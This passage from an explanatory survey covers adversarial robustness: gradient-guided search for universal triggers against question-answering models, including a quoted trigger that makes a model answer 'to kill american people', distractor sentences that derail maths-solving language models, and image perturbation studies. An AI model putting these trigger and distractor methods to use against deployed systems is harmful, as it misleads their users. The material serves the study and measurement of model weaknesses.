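where L is the loss for the false answer, averaged over a batch of questions. Suppose e is (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (1, −2). Switching to a word at (0.1, 0.9) gives −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9, while a word at (0.6, 0.6) gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The first word should lower the loss, so it is the better choice. This is the same linear approximation as in FGSM, except that the attacker has to choose from a list of words. The search keeps several promising sequences at each step, because the approximation can be wrong.

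The trigger for "why" questions was "why how; known because: to kill american people." When Wallace and colleagues put it at the start of the paragraph, BiDAF answered 31.6% of 155 questions with the trigger's last four words. A second version of BiDAF, which had different word embeddings and which they hadn't used to find the trigger, gave that answer to 49.7%. Removing "known" and some of the punctuation raised this to 72.9%, but they found the shorter trigger by querying the second model.

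To see why the triggers worked, Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its first word, such as "who" or "when". The triggers then succeeded against BiDAF at least 96% of the time. BiDAF evidently tended to select any phrase that looked like the right type of answer, and the rest of the question only partly corrected this tendency. Words that often appear near real answers, such as "because", also made the triggers more effective, but triggers made only from such words did little better than the false answer alone.

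Most of these triggers are nonsense, so people can easily notice them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the nonsense to the search, which updates each word separately, and describes a later method that generates the whole phrase together.

### Arithmetic with an extra sentence

Arithmetic word problems are convenient for testing whether irrelevant text distracts a language model, because a researcher can add a sentence that doesn't change the correct answer. Most of these tests build on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems.

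Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, started with 100 problems that OpenAI's models of the time could solve. They added one irrelevant sentence to each problem and varied the sentence's topic, the names in it and the size of the number it contained. The added sentences were all short but differed in how closely they related to the problem, which partly controls for length. Related sentences generally caused more errors.

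Of the problems that the models solved with the basic prompts, they still solved no more than 18% with every kind of added sentence. Like robust accuracy, this figure counts a problem as solved only if the model answers correctly after every change, so average accuracy was much higher. Accuracy improved when the researchers told the models to ignore irrelevant information or took the most common of several answers.

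Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the added text harder to dismiss in *GSM-Symbolic*. Their GSM-NoOp test adds a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the calculation. One of its problems runs roughly as follows:

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a little smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

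The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the models tested, accuracy fell by between 17.5 points (OpenAI's o1-preview) and 65.7 points (Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini). These results are from 2024, and none of these models is current.

It is debatable how many of these errors come from real distraction. People normally mention a detail for a reason, and school problems rarely include numbers that the solution doesn't need. A reader might therefore suppose that Oliver throws the small kiwis away, although this isn't stated. Such a reading is much less plausible when a question about Lucy's bank balance mentions someone else's rent. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information helps, which suggests that some errors come from assuming that every number matters. Testing people on the same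 problems, as Jia and Liang did for reading, would show how natural that assumption is.

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added obviously irrelevant text to maths problems. They searched for distracting sentences using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, then tried them on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. Adding a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

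Doubling a model's error rate can lower its accuracy only slightly, for example from 98% to 96%. The added sentences also made some answers much longer. Longer answers take more time and cost more money to generate, but they don't lower accuracy if they are still correct.

### Reasoning models in 2026

*DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali word problems with added distractors. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model without special reasoning training, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one collection. Reasoning models did much better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. The best of them, Qwen 3 8B, had an overall accuracy of 71.4%.

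The size of a drop in accuracy can be misleading when a model is weak to begin with. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 percentage points on another collection, which the study attributes to its low starting accuracy of 26.4%. The low starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the model could have lost up to 26.4 points. It lost about 12% of its correct answers, while Qwen 2.5 3B lost about 76%.

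The most damaging distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the problem, which agrees with the 2023 finding about related sentences. Error rates with these distractors ranged from 46% to 94%, depending on the type of model. The reasoning models also produced about 5.2 times as much text as the standard ones, but this comparison between models doesn't show that distractors made the answers longer.

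*Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it writes the next one, in a small reasoning model called Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The text added to the problems was plainly useless. For example, a problem that mentions a cat and a dog might also give a 46% probability that they have certain weights. Attention to the distracting words was far higher when the model answered wrongly. This fits the idea that those words caused the errors, but the model might also return to them because its reasoning has already gone wrong. A stronger test would be to reduce the attention directly and check whether the errors disappear.

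All the models named in these two studies are small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, so their losses don't show how the largest current models would do. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) studies how distractors cause models to fail on problems like those in GSM8K.

Irrelevant information may cause more trouble in longer tasks. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added noise to the inputs of agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In most settings, though not in deliveries, reasoning models had lower robustness scores than models that answered without extended reasoning. The researchers read the models' working and found that reasoning models often invented explanations that made the noise seem sensible instead of filtering it out.

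*DAGGER* found the opposite, that reasoning helped, but its tasks are very different. In a short word problem, a model can use the extra reasoning to check which numbers matter. An agent acts on its conclusions, so an invented explanation early on can affect every later step. An agent also usually has good reason to trust the output of its tools, so some of these errors may come from believing bad information rather than from distraction by irrelevant information.

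## What test accuracy leaves out

Test accuracy predicts performance on new inputs only if those inputs are random draws from the same source as the test set. The attacks on images and text differ in what they change and how much access they need, but they all violate this condition. The table shows how it fails in the main cases.

| Case | What changes | Access needed | Does the right answer stay the same? | Effect on other models | Why the test score doesn't apply |
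|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation made for one image | Many pixels, slightly | Gradient of the model or a surrogate | Nearly always, at small limits | Often causes some wrong label, less often a chosen one | Someone picked the input because a model fails on it |
| Universal perturbation | The same faint pattern on every image | Gradient of at least one model | Yes | Fooled other ImageNet networks on 39 to 74% of images | The source is different |
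| AddOneSent | One misleading sentence | None | Yes | Lowered the average F1 score of sixteen models by 28.8 points | The source is different |
| AddAny | Ten added words | Thousands of queries, with probabilities | Yes | Other models mostly scored 45 to 61 | The source is different, and someone picked the words because a model fails on them |
| Digits redrawn by hand | Strokes that turn one digit into another | None | No | Not made for a particular model | The source is different, and so is the right answer |
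| Irrelevant remark in a maths problem | One added remark | None | Yes, though some remarks could mislead a careful reader | Lowered the accuracy of every model in the 2024 test | The source is different |

A model with a high test score can still fail badly for three reasons. Its errors may be too rare for random testing to find, it may rely on patterns that hold only in data from the same source as the test set, or someone may deliberately search for inputs it gets wrong. These problems often occur together, but they need different tests.

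### Errors that random testing misses

Suppose a network makes no errors in 10,000 random trials. If its true error rate were 0.03%, the chance of that result would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.03%. That bound doesn't measure how quickly an attacker could find an error, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that in the experiments with concentric spheres, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the error rate was below one in 100 million.

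Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how often random changes make a network misclassify an image when an attack is known to succeed on it. They split three image collections into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a network on each pair. For every image on which a gradient attack succeeded, they made 2,000 random changes, with a Euclidean length of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack's change. They also tested ready-made ImageNet networks.

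The last three columns give the share of vulnerable images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error. Except for ImageNet, the figures are medians over the pairs of classes.

| Test images | Test accuracy | Vulnerable to the attack | Random, up to 2 times as long | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
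| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

A simple example with a flat decision boundary shows why random changes rarely produce adversarial examples. Suppose the boundary is at a distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and a tester adds a random change of length 10. The part of the change that points towards the boundary typically has a length of about 10/√3,072, or 0.18. The change crosses the boundary only if that part is longer than 1, which happens about once in 70 million tries. Sutton and colleagues prove that this probability shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

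By this calculation, 2,000 tries would find an error for about 0.003% of images, but the measured figure was 40.57%. The flat model underestimates random testing because real boundaries curve and the attack may have missed closer errors. Even so, in three of the four collections, the longest random changes found no error for most of the vulnerable images.

Sutton and colleagues also describe an exception. If typical images lie closer to the boundary as the number of dimensions grows, random changes continue to cause errors at a steady rate. A network like that would make obvious mistakes in ordinary use. The errors stay hidden when the gap between the images and the boundary is too wide for random noise to cross but small enough for an attacker to cross.

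### What errors in noise reveal

Random noise can still be informative if it is strong enough to cause some errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the error rate in noise to predict how far away the nearest adversarial example should be. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every number in an image. If the boundary is flat and the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, the distance from the original image to the boundary is

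d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23.

The formula doesn't include the number of pixels because only the part of the noise that points straight towards the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ in any number of dimensions. But the total length of the noise is typically σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers, that is 0.1 × 388, or 38.8. So if a network makes errors on 1% of these noisy pictures, an attacker can cause an error with a change about 167 times shorter than the noise.

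This also helps explain why Sutton and colleagues found so few errors. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary to cause errors 1% of the time, but their random changes were at most 10 times as long as the attack. Even if a network makes no errors on 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image (σ = 0.1), a flat boundary could still be only 0.34 away, within the standard Euclidean limit of 0.5.

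Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so a distance estimated from the noise errors for one wrong class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

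Ford and colleagues also give a limit that holds whatever the shape of the error region. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, with a median distance equal to this limit. The theorem covers the noisy copies but not the original image, which could be further from an error. The networks they tested were already close to the limit, so developers could make them much more robust on noisy images only by reducing their error rate in noise.

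Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer to the original images than we should expect from the errors networks make on noisy images. This connects the two weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people recognise easily.

Measuring accuracy on noisy images is a quick check on new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had only hidden the gradient, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. The check isn't conclusive, because Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without being more accurate on noisy images.

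Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy. Some of the difference may come from their tasks, one of which had ten classes and the other two. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.15 still classified only 77.5% of noisy test images correctly, compared with 99.9% of noisy training images.

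### Patterns that fail outside the test set

A pattern can work throughout a test set and fail elsewhere, even if nobody is trying to fool the model. The SQuAD models that chose the sentence most like the question are one example. Ford and colleagues found another by accident. Their ImageNet network, trained on noisy pictures, was 57% accurate on pictures with severe noise added directly. The published version of the same test stores the noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference, but the network was only 10% accurate on that version.

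The network had probably learned to cope with one precise kind of noise, which compression changes slightly. A test set made the same way as the training data would not have revealed this. High robust accuracy doesn't rule out such failures either. On pictures with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one.

The best evidence in favour of test accuracy comes from the rebuilt ImageNet test set mentioned in the first section. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, down to the instructions for the people who checked the labels. All the models did worse on the new images, but their ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

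| Model | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

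Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the lower scores. Chance could account for only about one percentage point, since the new ImageNet test set has 10,000 images. Another possibility was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over years of repeated use. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning. But for ImageNet, the relationship between the scores was roughly

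new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so a model that was 5 points better on the old test was about 5.6 points better on the new one. The slope for CIFAR-10 was even steeper, at 1.69.

The remaining explanation is that the images themselves differ. Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly when they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images. The new pictures were evidently a little harder, although the researchers had tried to copy the original selection. A score of 83% therefore depends partly on how someone chose the pictures, and it isn't the share of all photographs that a network gets right. The ranking of networks is more dependable than their scores, so a developer choosing between ordinary classifiers for ordinary photographs can reasonably rely on it.

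Ranking models by test accuracy is much less useful for predicting how they perform under attack. The 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues is less accurate than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images but far more accurate on perturbed ones. KAR and BERT also swapped ranks under AddOneSent.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

How much adversarial examples matter for security depends on what real attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on tiny perturbations mostly addresses a threat that doesn't exist. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes and found no convincing case. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it. Spammers design their images from scratch. Knocking over a stop sign works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning,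 so someone who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can do that instead.

An attacker may succeed without altering any inputs, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the error rate, so ordinary test accuracy is the right measure of this risk. The ordinary version of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 95.2%, so the attack takes about 21 attempts. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, which makes this simple attack easier against the robust version, where it takes about eight attempts.

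Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network without limiting the size of the change. They drew a line across a digit at a random place and angle, which left the digit readable, and needed a median of six queries to find an error. Another attack altered only the background and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection of the paper. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them to fool other models. FGSM examples make up a tiny part of input space, but an attacker can produce one on demand, which gives more control than an ordinary mistake on a test image does.

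Goodfellow suggests choosing a model according to how often it will face attacks. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack, while the leading robust network of 2024 scores 93.68% and 73.71%. Their overall accuracy is equal when q is about 1.5%, and the robust network is the better choice if attacks are more common than that. For the 2017 network, the break-even point is about 15%. These figures assume that attackers keep to the 8/255 limit and that all errors are equally serious, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt both assumptions.

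A more realistic use for faint perturbations has appeared since 2018. In Zhang and colleagues' attacks on commercial models, the changes could be visible, but an obviously damaged picture would have been useless.

The criticism is strongest against papers that present a gain in robust accuracy as a gain in security. It is weaker against work that uses small perturbations to study what networks learn, which was the original purpose of the research.

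### What the networks have learned

One interpretation of adversarial examples is that a network with 95% test accuracy hasn't learned what a dog is. Someone who understood the concept wouldn't change their answer because of a faint pattern added to a photo, or confidently see a dog in what looks like static. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment supports another view, that the network has learned real patterns which people don't use.

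Fur texture may predict the label "dog" in nearly every photograph without being what people mean by the word. A test set from the same source as the training photographs can't show whether the network would agree with people about a photograph with altered texture.

The contrast with people would be weaker if the same perturbations affected human vision. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave ten networks an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Each colour value changed by 32/255, four times the usual limit and visible on a screen. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

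A perturbation could lower people's accuracy just by making the picture less clear. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also added the same perturbations upside down. These flipped perturbations barely affected the networks. Participants made more mistakes on average when the perturbations were the right way up. For cats and dogs, this was true of 22 of the 35 people tested.

In another condition, neither label was right. Participants might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and then have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label the perturbation was designed to produce more often than chance. Loss of image quality can't easily explain this, since it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

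With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may correct a first impression using its many feedback connections, which these networks lack. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations that nobody knows how to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Later studies have given mixed results. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, again found that adversarial changes to images influence people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) examined whether people can tell how a machine labelled an image made to fool it. It reports that people's choices reliably agreed with the machine's label for many kinds of image, including altered photographs and patterns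 that look like television static.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) challenges that result. In its experiments, agreement was weak, varied widely between people and images, and depended on which images and alternative labels the researchers chose. For example, if only one label suits the colours in an image, a person can guess it without seeing the object. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

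People can also guess that a network might label a pattern a "baseball" without mistaking it for one themselves. The brief-viewing experiment is therefore better evidence that people and networks share some weaknesses, but it shows only a small bias in people's first impressions under unusual conditions. The same perturbations fooled networks 57% to 89% of the time, even though the researchers hadn't used those networks to make them.

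### Getting the same question right every time

Test accuracy is an average, so it also doesn't show how a model's errors are spread. Language models can give different answers when asked the same question twice, and two models with 97% accuracy on a single try can differ when questions are repeated. If one model's errors are random, it will answer a question correctly four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and sixteen times in a row only 61% of the time. If the other always fails on the same 3% of questions and gets the rest right, it will answer 97% of the questions correctly however many times they are repeated.

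*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures this kind of consistency. It has 544 questions that most people can answer easily, arranged in 136 families of four closely related questions. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

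To pass a family under the strictest measure, a model has to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from leading companies. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when the researchers gave credit for success within four tries, so they could do the tasks, but not every time.

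For the 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Such a gap is a problem when a model works unsupervised, because one wrong answer can spoil a long chain of steps.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text questions.

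Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions in general. Selecting questions this way is a mild form of searching for errors, though the models with the best scores weren't necessarily among the five.

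The benchmark's variants are ordinary questions, whereas an attack alters a question until a particular model fails. A low consistency score therefore shows that a model can be unreliable without any attacker. A high score would not show that the model can withstand an attack, because four variants are a tiny sample of the changes an attacker could try.
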